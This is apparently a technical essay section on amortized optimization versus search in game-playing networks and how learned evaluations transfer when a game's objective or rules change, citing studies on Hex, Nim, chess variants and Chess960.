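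The classic case is AlphaGo Zero, the Go program from which DeepMind developed AlphaZero. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) gives the full program's rating as 5,185. The network alone, playing its most probable move without look-ahead, reached only 3,055, slightly below the 3,144 of the earliest AlphaGo program.

Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, offers a newer and more detailed comparison. Braun trained a small AlphaZero-style network for two and a half days on eight graphics processors, and then matched it against limited versions of the chess engine Stockfish. The weights were the same in every row of this table:

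| Searches per move | Elo rating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

Half of the total gain comes from the first hundred searches. Each later gain requires ten times as much work and is smaller than the one before.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tried to compress Stockfish's search into a network that doesn't search. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning for each of 15.3 billion combinations of position and move, and a network with 270 million parameters learned to predict these estimates. In a tournament among programs, the network was rated 2,299, and Stockfish, with 50 milliseconds per move, was rated 2,711. In the same tournament, AlphaZero was rated 1,777 when it used only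 its move probabilities and 2,470 with 400 simulations. Leela Chess Zero, a similar program, was rated 2,292 and 2,858 under the same two conditions.

Ruoss and colleagues' network is better known for its grandmaster-level rating of 2,895, which comes from fast games against people on the website Lichess. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) points out that ratings from human players and ratings from matches between engines are on different scales. Against other programs on Lichess, the network's rating was 2,299.

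One of the network's weaknesses came from the training data, which gave every forced mate the same value, a 100% chance of winning. Many moves therefore looked equally good in an overwhelmingly won position. The network would sometimes switch between winning plans without completing any, and could draw the game. Ruoss and colleagues worked around this by letting Stockfish choose the move in such positions.

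Networks without search have improved since. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report a rating of 2,374 for a network that plays its top-ranked move, and 2,466 if it evaluates the position after each legal move and picks the best. They calibrated their ratings to Ruoss and colleagues' network, so the second figure is roughly what AlphaZero reached with 400 simulations. Search still helps the better networks, but by widely varying amounts. *CHSM8* (2026) reports that another recent program, ChessLFM, gained about 310 points from its search and took 30 times as long per move. The best engines all search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) quotes April 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela.

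Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, worked out an exchange rate between training and search. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on the board game Hex, on boards small enough for an existing program to play perfectly, and tested them with search trees of different sizes. On the 9-by-9 board, ten times as much computation in training could replace about fifteen times as much during play, down to a search of a single position. This surprised Jones, who had thought of computation during play as much the cheaper of the two and had not expected one to replace the other so easily. The explanation that Jones settled on afterwards is that a search has to optimize only the position at hand, while training has to optimize over every position that might come up. (The relation between training and strength seems to hold beyond Hex. According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling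 and Zipf's Law* (2024), it is similar in Connect Four and Pentago.)

The exchange rate between training and search applies to one objective. If the objective changes, the extra training was for the old one, but a larger search can at least look further ahead for positions that the new scoring rule can evaluate.

### Two errors that are easy to confuse

All of these ratings measure how well a network plays for the objective it trained on. They give no information about how it would do if the objective changed. Write $f$ for the training cost and $f'$ for the new one. The two errors are

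$$\begin{aligned}
\text{amortization gap:} \quad & \mathbb{E}_c\bigl[f(\hat{x}(c);c) - \min_x f(x;c)\bigr],\\
\text{error after the change:} \quad & \mathbb{E}_c\bigl[f'(\hat{x}(c);c) - \min_x f'(x;c)\bigr].
\end{aligned}$$

Training reduces the amortization gap. It has no reason to reduce the error after the change, since $f'$ appears nowhere in the training formula.

If the best answer in the straight-line example changes from $c^2$ to $1-c^2$, the line $c - \tfrac{1}{6}$ has an average error of 0.45, which is 81 times its amortization gap before the change. A function that learned $c^2$ exactly would have had no amortization gap, but its error after the change would be slightly higher than the line's, at 0.47. In the corridor example, a policy that outputs "right" in all ten cells also has no amortization gap, but if the prize moves to cell 0, a walker who follows the policy from any other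 cell never reaches it.

Direct optimization avoids this problem as long as it can compute the new objective, because a solver given $f'$ instead of $f$ minimises $f'$. But in chess, computing the new objective for a move requires knowing how the game will end, and the program relies on a learned evaluation for that.

There is an amortized remedy, which is to make the goal part of the context. The network then takes in a state $s$ and a goal $g$, and training minimises the average cost over both:

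$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{s,g}\bigl[f(\hat{x}_\theta(s,g);\,s,g)\bigr].$$

Goal-conditioned value functions, which a later section covers, apply this idea to values. In the corridor, the network could learn to go right if the prize's cell has a higher number than the current cell and left if it has a lower one. A new prize position would then be another context, and the error after the move would be an amortization gap, which training does reduce.

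This works for goals like those in training. If the goal was always to the right of the walker during training, the network could ignore the goal input and output "right" every time without doing worse in training. An input that is just a cell number also can't express an objective such as reaching cell 10 without ever stepping left. Covering more goals makes the learning problem harder too. Amos notes that fully amortized models tend to work best when the range of contexts is not too large, so a network trained on many goals will probably have a larger amortization gap on each one than a network of the same size trained on that goal alone.

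### Is deep learning mostly amortized?

The AI researcher Beren Millidge claims that deep learning mostly produces amortized optimizers. A supervised network learns from solved examples, then answers new problems in a single pass. Model-free reinforcement learning is similar. The reward determines how the weights change during training, but the finished policy generalises from behaviour that earned reward before, rather than calculating which action would bring the most reward.

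Millidge thinks this matters for safety. Given enough computation, a direct optimizer can find a plan unlike anything it has done before. An amortized optimizer's behaviour in a new situation depends on how its function generalises, so Millidge expects it to stay close to earlier behaviour, and hopes that scaling laws (the regular relations between a model's size, data and performance) will make it predictable. However, Millidge thinks the most likely design for a powerful system is a hybrid with a large amortized part, as in AlphaGo, rather than a purely amortized system. People seem to be hybrids too, acting on habit in familiar situations and planning when a problem is new and important.

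Some readers replied that amortized training might produce a direct optimizer, because the best way to predict solutions may be to search for them inside the network. Alignment researchers call such a learned model a mesa-optimizer. Millidge accepts the possibility but thinks current networks make it difficult, since a single pass has a fixed number of steps and no obvious way to branch as a tree search does. One critic found this too confident because so little is known about what direct optimization requires. Another pointed out that a language model reads its own output as it writes, which lets it spread a calculation over many passes.

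The hope about predictability seems weaker to me than the classification itself. Another objection to it is that scaling laws describe performance on data like the training data, and may not describe what happens under other conditions. A change of objective is an extreme departure from the training conditions.

### The cost of switching goals

Millidge also claims that the ability to switch goals while running requires a lot of computation, so designers should not expect it by default. The argument starts from a planner with three separate parts: a world model, a reward function and a procedure that searches for the best plan. Designers can replace the reward function without changing the other parts. But planning from scratch at every step takes a lot of computation, so designers amortize the work into policies and value functions. These take less computation to run, but they depend on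 the reward, so a policy for one reward may be very bad for another.

A system that learns only from reward can lose still more flexibility, because its training doesn't favor keeping information irrelevant to that reward. To stay ready for any goal, it would have to store facts that are useless for its present task and give up shortcuts that work only for that task. Millidge therefore sees complete separation of goals from planning as one end of a trade-off. Where a system falls between the ends depends on how much flexibility its designers need and what resources they have. The chess ratings support the claim about efficiency, since even a hundred searches multiply the work of choosing a move. They don't show how much strength a program would have to give up to play for many different objectives.

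Millidge presented this as a challenge to the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Readers objected that the thesis is about which systems are possible, so it could be true even if no capable system can change its goal after it is built. Millidge agreed that the distinction was important, said that the argument concerned only goal-switching at runtime, and moved this explanation from a footnote into the main text.

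Tomašev and colleagues applied AlphaZero to chess variants, including one with a changed win condition. The method still worked, so it is independent of the goal in the design sense. But it needed a new network, which leaves open whether a trained network could switch goals at runtime.

Another reader suggested that large models trained on broad data have a limited form of runtime flexibility, because they can pursue any goal that is plausible given their training data, including most goals a person might have. Such models would be amortized over goals as well as situations, and their flexibility would be least reliable for goals that people rarely write about.

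## How far look-ahead can correct an evaluation learned for another objective

Adding a new objective to the search's scoring rule leaves the old one in the evaluations at the leaves, the states where the search stops. Which objective determines the next action depends largely on search depth, and the corridor is small enough that the effect of depth can be calculated exactly.

The prize is now in cell 0, so entering that cell gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Cell 10 becomes an ordinary cell with a wall behind it. The walker starts at cell 4 and, before each step, searches to depth $d$ by considering every sequence of $d$ steps. For each sequence, it adds the discounted rewards under the new rule to $0.9^d$ times the old value of the cell where the sequence stops.

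At depth 3, the best plan that begins with a step right ends at cell 7 and scores $0.9^3 \times 0.810 = 0.590$. The best plan that begins with a step left reverses direction immediately, ends at cell 5 and scores 0.478. So the walker steps right, plans again, steps right again, and ends up staying at the wrong end of the corridor.

A depth-4 search reaches the new prize, which is four steps left of cell 4 and worth $0.9^3 = 0.729$ from there. Going right still scores 0.590, so the walker goes left and collects the prize.

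Here the walker heads for the new prize exactly when the search depth is at least the distance to it. A prize $d$ steps away is worth $0.9^{d-1}$, while a plan that misses the prize in $d$ steps is worth at most $0.9^d$, since no old value is above 1. A search just deep enough to find the prize therefore always selects it. A shallower search scores plans by the old values alone, so from cell 10 the walker needs depth 10.

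This depends on the new prize being as large as the old one. If the new prize were only 0.5, its discounted value from cell 4 would be 0.365, and at depth 4 the walker would still go right, where the best plan scores 0.590. Plans that stop near the old goal would score highest until depth 10, when discounting would reduce their score to 0.349, below 0.365.

### A bound on the loss

The same reasoning gives a bound for any discounted problem. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest difference, over all states, between the old evaluation and the optimal values for the new objective. The search uses the new rewards and a correct model of the dynamics, so its only errors come from the old evaluation at the leaves.

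*Newton's method for reinforcement learning and model predictive control* (Bertsekas, 2022) shows that looking $d$ steps ahead is the same as looking one step ahead with better values, obtained by applying the Bellman optimality equation $d-1$ times to the original evaluation. Each application multiplies the largest possible error by $\gamma$, because the rewards are right and only the discounted value of the next state is wrong. If the original evaluation is off by at most $\varepsilon$, the error after $d-1$ applications is at most $\gamma^{d-1}\varepsilon$.

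The final step of look-ahead discounts once more, so the score of each action is off by at most $\gamma^d\varepsilon$. In the worst case the search overrates a bad action by that much and underrates the best one by the same amount, which makes its choice worse by $2\gamma^d\varepsilon$. It can repeat this mistake at every step, and the discounted sum of all those losses is

$$\text{loss} \le 2\gamma^d\varepsilon\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\cdots) = \frac{2\gamma^d\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

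*TD-M(PC)$^2$* (2025) states the one-step version of this result as a lemma. Halving the bound takes about seven more steps of look-ahead with a discount of 0.9, and 69 with a discount of 0.99.

The bound can be very loose. In the corridor, $\varepsilon$ is 0.57, because cell 9 has an old value of 1.000 and a new one of 0.430. The loss can't exceed 1, and the bound only drops below 1 at depth 24, although depth 10 is enough from every cell.

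Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, cites the stronger result that, for problems with finitely many states and actions and a discount below 1, a long enough look-ahead gives an optimal policy however bad the evaluation is. This is because, as the look-ahead gets longer, the errors in the scores eventually become smaller than the gap between the best action and the next best. The practical difficulty is computation. A typical chess position has around 35 legal moves, so each extra move of exhaustive look-ahead multiplies the work by about 35.

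*Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) proves a similar bound for planning with a learned model. The bound adds terms for the model's errors and for a search that fails to find the best plan, and more depth does not remove either term.

### Objectives that pay at every step

In the corridor, the new objective makes no difference until the search reaches the prize. Engineers often use objectives with a penalty at every step, and for those a short look-ahead can be enough. Their usual method, model predictive control, plans a few steps ahead, adds an estimate of the remaining penalty, carries out the first action and plans again. Bertsekas points out that this is very similar to AlphaZero's design.

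Suppose a controller moves a cart along a line. From position $x$ it chooses a shift $u$, which takes the cart to $x+u$, and pays $x^2+u^2$. The goal is thus to hold the cart at 0 without much effort. Bertsekas's formulas for this kind of problem give an optimal remaining cost of $1.618x^2$. Now change the target to 10, so that each step costs $(x-10)^2+u^2$, but keep $1.618x^2$ as the evaluation at the leaves. The cart comes to rest at these positions:

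| Steps of look-ahead | Resting position |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 6.18 |
| 3 | 8.54 |
| 4 | 9.44 |

With one step of look-ahead, the changed cost applies only to the cart's current position, which the controller can't change, so the controller behaves exactly as before. Each further step of look-ahead reduces the remaining distance to the target by about 62%. This example has no discounting. The old evaluation loses influence because the controller can correct the cart's position within a few steps, so where the plan ends has little effect on the best first action.

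Bertsekas claims more generally that when a problem's parameters change during operation, replanning with an updated model works well because look-ahead still acts as a step of Newton's method on the changed Bellman equation. Newton's method is a fast way to solve equations by repeated correction. The step leaves very little error if the evaluation is already close to the new optimal values, but the controller may perform badly if the evaluation is too far from them.

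For such failures, Bertsekas suggests a more powerful network or a longer look-ahead. When the objective has changed, only the longer look-ahead helps without retraining, because a more powerful network trained on the old objective would only estimate the old values more accurately. Bertsekas also notes that games have not shown this benefit of replanning, because their rules stay the same.

### Why games are harder

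Chess has no discount, and with $\gamma = 1$ the bound is infinite. In the corridor, for example, every cell from 0 to 9 has an old value of 1 without discounting, because the walker is sure to reach the old prize eventually. A search that finds the new prize also gives it a score of 1, so reaching it ties with every plan that stops in one of those cells, and searching deeper doesn't break the tie.

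In a game program, a confident old evaluation likewise counts as much as a real win under the new rule. AlphaZero's averaging can make this worse. In the selfmate example, 50 simulations might follow a move that forces selfmate. If 30 of them reach the mate and return $+1$, while the other 20 stop earlier, in positions where White has given up a lot of material, and return $-0.8$, the average is 0.28. An ordinary strong move with an average of 0.9 would score much higher, though it does nothing to bring about selfmate. An exhaustive search of both moves to the end of the game would rank them correctly, but that is rarely possible.

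The search may not find the mate, because AlphaZero's move probabilities also come from training on the old objective. Suppose the sacrifice that begins the selfmate has a probability of 0.001 and an average value of $-0.9$ once the search tries it, while a favourite move has a probability of 0.5 and an average value of 0.1. Under the selection rule, the search never tries the sacrifice in 800 simulations and tries it only about six times in a million. The next moves may also have low probabilities, so those six simulations would probably follow other continuations.

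This kind of neglect is most harmful at the root. Bertsekas argues that look-ahead must be precise at its first step, while rough approximations at later steps do little damage. He warns that Monte Carlo tree search often prunes moves at the first step.

An experimenter could give all moves equal probability, but then 800 simulations would not cover every combination of one move by each player in a typical chess position. Equal probabilities cause a further problem if the program has learned its model of the environment. DeepMind's MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, doesn't receive the rules and learns to predict rewards, values and move probabilities for imagined sequences of actions. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) tested its search on the original objective, with the learned probabilities and with equal ones. With equal probabilities, the search worked to some extent on the simple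 task of balancing a pole, but failed completely in a lunar landing task and in the video game *Breakout*. The paper suggests that the learned probabilities also keep the search away from actions for which the model is inaccurate, but a new objective may require those actions.

### Opposite goals with almost the same values

When a new goal is the opposite of the old one, it is tempting to reverse the sign of the evaluation. For a single agent, the correct relation is

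$$V^*_{-R}(s) = \max_\pi\bigl(-V^\pi_R(s)\bigr) = -\min_\pi V^\pi_R(s).$$

When the reward is negated, the new optimal value is minus the lowest return that any policy could get under the old reward, but the old $V^*$ gives only the highest. If entering cell 10 of the original corridor gave a reward of $-1$ instead of $1$, the optimal value would be 0 in every other cell, since the walker can always stay away. Negating the old $V^*$ would instead give $-1$ for cell 9.

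In two-player games, opposite goals can have nearly identical values. In Nim, the players take turns removing any number of objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. In the inverted game, that player loses. The two versions have the same winning and losing positions except when every heap has at most one object, where they are reversed.

Once every remaining heap has one object, the players have no real choices left, and the result depends on whether the number of heaps is odd or even. The player who faces the last heap of two or more objects can decide this by removing the whole heap or leaving one object. So in both versions, each player is trying to be the one who faces that heap.

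Three heaps of up to seven objects each can be arranged in 512 ways, counting empty heaps and treating the heaps as distinct. The old evaluation is correct for the inverted game in 504 of these arrangements, and its negation is correct in the other 8. With heaps of 3 and 5, for example, the only winning move in either version is to reduce the 5 to 3, and the negated evaluation would rate that move below every other.

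The eight exceptions still matter. Suppose a player of the inverted game faces heaps of 1 and 2. The search scores finished games by the inverted rule and evaluates all other leaves with perfect values for ordinary Nim. The table gives each move's score for the player who makes it, with $+1$ for a win.

| Move | Heaps left | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the heap of 1 | 2 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
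| Take one object from the heap of 2 | 1 and 1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Take the whole heap of 2 | 1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |

At depth 1 the player leaves two heaps of one object each. That would win ordinary Nim, but here the opponent takes one object and the player loses by having to take the other. At depth 2 all three moves look like wins. At depth 3 the search reaches the end of every game and finds the only winning move, which is to take the whole heap of 2 and leave the opponent the last object.

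A search of depth 1 with the old evaluation plays the inverted game perfectly as long as two or more heaps have at least two objects. When only one such heap is left, with single objects beside it, the search chooses the wrong move and loses a game it could have won. The depth needed to prevent this depends on the number of single objects, because the old values are wrong from that point to the end of the game. With heaps of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2, the search needs depth 6.

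The fraction of positions that an old evaluation gets right is a poor guide to how well a program using it will play for a new goal. Nim's values may not be typical of other games, such as Hex with the win condition inverted.

### How much search adds in practice

Experiments with a fixed objective give some idea of how much search can compensate for an inaccurate evaluation. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, tested MuZero on eight tasks, including video games, simulated robots, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and Go on a 9-by-9 board. They scaled the scores so that an untrained network got 0 and the full program got 100. An agent that searched during training but chose its actions without search afterwards had a median score of 90.3. An agent that never looked more than one step ahead, even in training, scored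 46.7.

Most of the benefit of search therefore came from its use in training the network. Using search to choose actions made a large difference only in Go and in Acrobot, a task in which the agent swings up a jointed pendulum. Bertsekas, by contrast, argues that look-ahead during play matters more than training, using chess and backgammon programs as his main examples. The chess ratings in the previous section also show large gains from search. The choice of task probably explains much of the disagreement.

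More search did not reliably help. When Hamrick and colleagues raised the number of simulations to 625, the median score was 4.7 points lower than with the usual number, possibly because errors in the learned model accumulated. Replacing the learned model with a perfect simulator gained only about 2 points over the usual program.

In their most relevant test for retargeting, Hamrick and colleagues replaced the tree search with a breadth-first search, which ignores the move probabilities and expands every action in turn. Performance collapsed even with the perfect simulator, which left the value function as the only learned part in use. In Sokoban, the breadth-first search did much worse than following the network's first guess without any search. They suggest that the values are least accurate after actions the policy rarely takes. This makes it risky to remove the move probabilities for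 a new objective, even if that objective could somehow use the old values.

They also tested a change in the environment, using unfamiliar mazes in a small version of *Pac-Man*. Search with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, and then performance dropped sharply. Search with the perfect simulator helped more, especially for agents trained on few mazes, but scores levelled off far below those of an agent trained directly on the new mazes.

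*Learning-Guided Planning in Large Dynamic Action Spaces* (2026) reports similar limits in route planning for a mobile charger with about 1,125 possible stops. In tests on ten scenarios, a search that simulated 32 transitions did no better than the learned policy alone. The first measurable gain, a small one, came at 128 transitions.

*Planning in Branch-and-Bound* (2025) comes closer to the problem of a mismatched evaluation. Branch-and-bound solves an optimization problem exactly by repeatedly splitting it into smaller ones, and the paper's program learns to choose the splits. Planning ahead with the learned model improved its choices on auction problems like those in training, but not on larger ones, where the value predictions were less accurate.

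## Game networks under changed rules and win conditions

Nim is small enough to solve completely, so the effect of inverting it on a player's values can be calculated. Larger games require experiments. The closest thing to a retargeting test on AlphaZero-style networks uses Hex. Two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells, and the first to join their own two sides of the board with an unbroken chain wins. Draws are impossible. In inverted (or misère) Hex, the player who completes a chain loses, while the board, stones and legal moves stay the same.

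### Hex with the win condition inverted

In *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) trained networks on variants of nine board games and then tested each network on the other variants of its game. Most variants differ in board size, a few in board shape or win condition. The networks apply the same small filters across the whole board, so the same weights work on a board of any size. Each network trained for 20 hours on 8 GPUs and 80 CPU cores, with 400 search iterations per move. In each test, the transferred network played 300 games against the network trained on that variant, and both searched 800 iterations per move.

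The search ran under the rules of that game. In inverted Hex it therefore scored every finished game correctly, and only the value estimates and move probabilities came from the old objective. The network's input covers such things as the stones, whose turn it is and the last two moves, and has no place for the win condition. (Some other designs do give the network the rules or the score margin as an input, and a later section covers them.)

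The table gives the share of games that each standard Hex network won on an 11×11 board. The last two columns are for networks that had trained for 20 more hours on inverted Hex.

| Network's original board | Standard Hex | Inverted Hex | Inverted, 20 more hours | Inverted, 20 more hours with new final layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 14.67% | 0.00% | 56.67% | 87.33% |
| 9×9 | 56.33% | 0.00% | 93.67% | 96.33% |
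| 11×11 | – | 0.00% | 98.33% | 93.00% |
| 13×13 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 57.33% | 73.33% |
| 19×19 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 3.33% | 0.67% |

Without further training, all five networks lost every game of inverted Hex. In the reverse transfer, the network for inverted Hex lost all 300 games on each of the five standard boards. After 300 straight losses, a true win rate above about 1% is very unlikely.

A zero in this table isn't always evidence about the objective. The 13×13 and 19×19 networks also lost every game of standard 11×11 Hex, which has the same objective they trained on. Games on big boards take longer, so these networks got less training in 20 hours. Even on the 19×19 board, the 7×7 network beat the 19×19 network in 92% of games, and the 9×9, 11×11 and 13×13 networks beat it in all of them. The 9×9 and 11×11 networks are more informative because they were good at standard 11×11 Hex and still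 won no games when the win condition changed.

The search could do little about this early in the game. A chain across an 11×11 board needs at least 11 stones, so no game can end before the 21st move. By the time the search could reach finished games, the program had presumably placed most of the stones based on the old value estimates and move probabilities.

We can't tell from these losses whether the networks steered play towards defeat or were merely useless. A plain tree search without a network would have been a good comparison, because a network that does worse than no network is doing harm. Soemers and colleagues used such a search as an opponent when comparing network designs, but not in the transfer experiments.

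Some changes of win condition lowered scores much less. In *Broken Line*, a player wins by completing a diagonal line of a given length. On a 9×9 board, the network trained on lines of five scored 49.67% when the game required lines of six, and the reverse transfer scored 47.17%. A line of six contains a line of five, so the two objectives favour many of the same positions. But draws evidently count as half a win in these figures, and after further training nearly all the *Broken Line* results were within a point of 50%, so many of these games were probably draws, which are little evidence of skill. On a small hexagonal board, the network trained on lines of three scored only 5.67% when the game required lines of four.

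### What further training reuses

After 20 hours of retraining on inverted Hex, the 11×11 network went from losing every game to winning 98.33% of them. Its opponent had also trained on inverted Hex for 20 hours, but from random weights. The retrained network had 40 hours of training in total, but someone who already has the original network needs only the last 20. A lot of what the network had learned for one objective was therefore useful for the opposite one.

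For the results in the last column of the table, Soemers and colleagues reset the final layers in front of the two outputs to random weights before the extra training. They hoped this would make the network's early games of self-play less biased towards the old objective. The 11×11 network still reached 93.00% and the 7×7 network did much better than before, so the earlier layers must have held most of what was useful. Those layers plausibly represent which stones connect and which cells matter for a chain, information a player needs whether the aim is to finish chains or to avoid them.

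Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, provide more direct evidence of shared board representations. They trained small transformers on move sequences from pairs of games related to Othello, which differ in what happens to captured pieces. They could read the contents of each square from a network's internal activity using a simple linear formula called a probe. Adding a probe's direction to that activity changed the board position on which the network based its predictions, and probes fitted to one game did this nearly as well in the other game as that game's own probes. The representations diverged only where the rules conflicted. However, these networks learned both games together, and they learned to predict legal moves rather than to win. The result supports the idea that board representations carry over between rule sets, but leaves open how values carry over.

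Training an existing network further was sometimes slower than starting from random weights, which researchers call negative transfer. After 20 more hours of training, the 19×19 network won only 3.33% of inverted games against a network that had started from random weights. Resetting its final layers did not help. The network's poor starting point can't be the whole explanation, because the same weights reached 44.67% after 20 more hours of training on standard 11×11 Hex, where the objective was unchanged.

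Transfer from inverted to standard Hex also helped less than transfer in the other direction. On the 11×11 board, the network that began with inverted Hex won 45.33% of standard games after further training, about what a network trained from scratch would have won. Networks that began with standard Hex on 7×7 and 9×9 boards reached 81.33% and 73.00%. Inverted games probably last longer, since both players avoid completing a chain, so a network gets less training in 20 hours. That could make a network trained on inverted Hex both a worse starting point and an easier opponent.

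The worst negative transfer came from Diagonal Hex, in which only diagonal connections count. The network trained on 11×11 Diagonal Hex won 6.33% of its games after further training on 11×11 Hex. Soemers and colleagues suggest that the connection rules may differ too much, or that the value output may be the cause, because ties are common in some versions of Diagonal Hex and impossible in Hex.

They also repeated the experiment with the network sizes equalised, and the 6.33% rose to 42.33%. Networks for the two games already had the same number of parameters, so the adjustment should have changed nothing, and the difference is probably variation between training runs. Single figures for further training therefore deserve some caution. A few failures did repeat exactly. The networks from 13×13 and 19×19 Diagonal Hex lost every game of 13×13 Hex both times.

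Win rates also depend on the strength of the opponent. A network trained on Minishogi, a version of shogi on a 5×5 board, won 97% of games at full shogi, without further training, against a network trained on shogi for 20 hours. But a network trained on Hasami Shogi, which has only one type of piece, scored 53% against the same opponent, so 20 hours was evidently not enough for the opponent to learn shogi well.

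### New networks for nine kinds of chess

Anyone with enough computing power can avoid the problem by training a new network for each set of rules. Tomašev and colleagues did this for their nine chess variants, using the same settings and a million training steps for each. They had no other programs to use as benchmarks for these variants, so they relied partly on the judgement of their co-author Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion. He studied the games and found many new patterns of play.

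The training method worked for all nine variants, but that does not show how well the old network for ordinary chess would have played any of them.

The new networks do show how much there was to relearn. For each variant, Tomašev and colleagues predicted the results of 10,000 fast games from piece counts alone, with the formula

$$g_w(s) = \tanh(w^{\top}d),$$

where $d$ lists the difference between the two players' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, plus a constant. Dividing the fitted weights $w$ by the weight for pawns gives the value of each piece in pawns:

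| Variant | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.50 |
| Stalemate wins | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
| Pawns may always advance two squares | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawns may move sideways | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

How much an evaluation has to change depends on the particular rule, and a new objective can require less relearning than a new way of moving. If pawns in chess can move sideways, the objective is still checkmate, but a knight loses about 40% of its value relative to a pawn. Piece values change much less if forcing stalemate counts as a win, even though that changes the objective.

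Opening play also stays close to ordinary chess when stalemate wins. Tomašev and colleagues sampled openings of 20 moves, ten by each player, from the move probabilities of the ordinary network. A typical opening was about 13 times less probable under the stalemate network, and about 33 billion times less probable under the network for sideways pawns, a variant with more legal moves. Kramnik thought that the stalemate rule mostly changes the assessment of certain endgames. A network trained on ordinary chess might play this variant well for most of the game and go wrong only near the end, much as values from ordinary Nim do in the inverted game.

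Under the new objective, 37.2% of decisive games ended in stalemate. The objective mattered less than this figure suggests, because stalemate and checkmate scored the same and the program often gave stalemate when it could have given checkmate.

### Legal moves and good moves

Networks that play without search show more clearly what the weights alone can do in an unfamiliar game. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to copy Stockfish's best move in more than 500 million positions. They first removed the few positions that can only arise after a pawn promotes, such as those with three white queens, so the network would not see them in training. The network could choose illegal moves, so the tests could measure how well it had learned the rules separately from how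 well it played.

The rules carried over well. The network always chose legal moves in familiar positions, and did so 97% of the time with extra pieces on the board. In the most extreme test, White had up to fifteen knights and four rooks. There, 90.20% of the network's moves were legal, but only 2.00% matched Stockfish's first choice and 13.80% were among its top ten. (Matching Stockfish is a harsh standard here, since a player with fifteen knights has many ways to win.)

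Full games of Horde, a chess variant, also tested the network on a new objective. White has 36 pawns and no king, and must checkmate Black as usual. Black has the ordinary pieces and wins by capturing all of White's pieces. The network made legal moves 96% of the time, but it finished last in a tournament against five weakened versions of Fairy-Stockfish, an engine for chess variants.

Mészáros and colleagues point out that the network did better as Black, where it had a new objective, than as White, where it had the old objective but a strange army. It won 31 of 250 games as White and 45 as Black. (Their text gives 76 wins as Black, but that must be the total for both colours, because their table shows White winning 205 of those games and there were no draws.) All five engines also won more games as Black, so Black was easier to play in this tournament, and the difference between the colours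 is poor evidence that the network adapted to capturing everything. Capturing pieces is often a good idea in ordinary chess, though, and that habit may have helped.

### How badly play suffers in Chess960

Chess960 shuffles the pieces on the back rank before the game and keeps the ordinary objective. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, write that the performance of transformer chess engines collapses under these conditions. Mészáros and colleagues, by contrast, found that on the website Lichess their network was about as good at Chess960 as at ordinary chess. The two papers measured very different things, and the only published rating in these papers that resembles a collapse comes from Ruoss and colleagues:

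| Experiment | Measure | Ordinary chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues, 9 million parameters | Lichess rating, mostly against programs | 2,054 | 1,539 |
| Mészáros and colleagues | Lichess rating, against people and programs | 1,550 | 1,571 |
| Mészáros and colleagues | Relative Elo among weakened versions of Stockfish | +88 | −110 |
| Lomasov and colleagues | Accuracy of detecting knight outposts inside the network | 83.60% | 72.36% |

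Lomasov and colleagues studied Ruoss and colleagues' largest network, which has 270 million parameters, but the 515-point drop was measured in the smallest. They had experts label 240 Chess960 positions with six strategic concepts, such as control of the centre, and tested whether probes fitted to ordinary positions could still detect those concepts in the network's activity. They didn't play any games. They summarise the loss of accuracy as 10–20%, but the individual results in their table fall by between 1.5 and 11.7 percentage points.

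The network could still play well despite a drop like that. It could represent a concept slightly differently in unfamiliar positions and still use it correctly, even if an old probe missed it. Probes fitted to Chess960 positions alone often did even worse, which Lomasov and colleagues take as a sign that such positions are harder for the network to interpret. A simpler explanation is that these probes were trained on only 40 examples of each concept.

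The playing results are easier to reconcile. Lichess rates each variant separately, so a rating compares a player with the people and programs that play the same variant. Human opponents can't use their memorised openings in Chess960 either, so they may get worse along with the network. Stockfish, by contrast, searches the same way wherever the pieces start. Mészáros and colleagues' network fell from third place out of six to fifth against it, a drop of about 240 points relative to the average of the five engines. That may understate the problem, because full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for each side in the Chess960 games, so the network didn't have to play the least familiar part of the game. The network was clearly weaker in unfamiliar positions but still far from useless.

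### Unfamiliar positions and changed objectives

Chess960 tests the effect of unfamiliar positions alone, because its objective is the same as in standard chess. Breakthrough, a race to the far side of the board, provides another such test and was one of the nine games that Soemers and colleagues studied. Their network for the ordinary 8×8 square board lost every game on a hexagonal board with sides of six cells, and networks for hexagonal boards lost almost every game on square ones. After 20 more hours of training on the 8×8 square board, the network from the smallest hexagonal board won 95.33% of its games there. So a change of positions alone can cause both the total failure and the quick recovery seen in inverted Hex.

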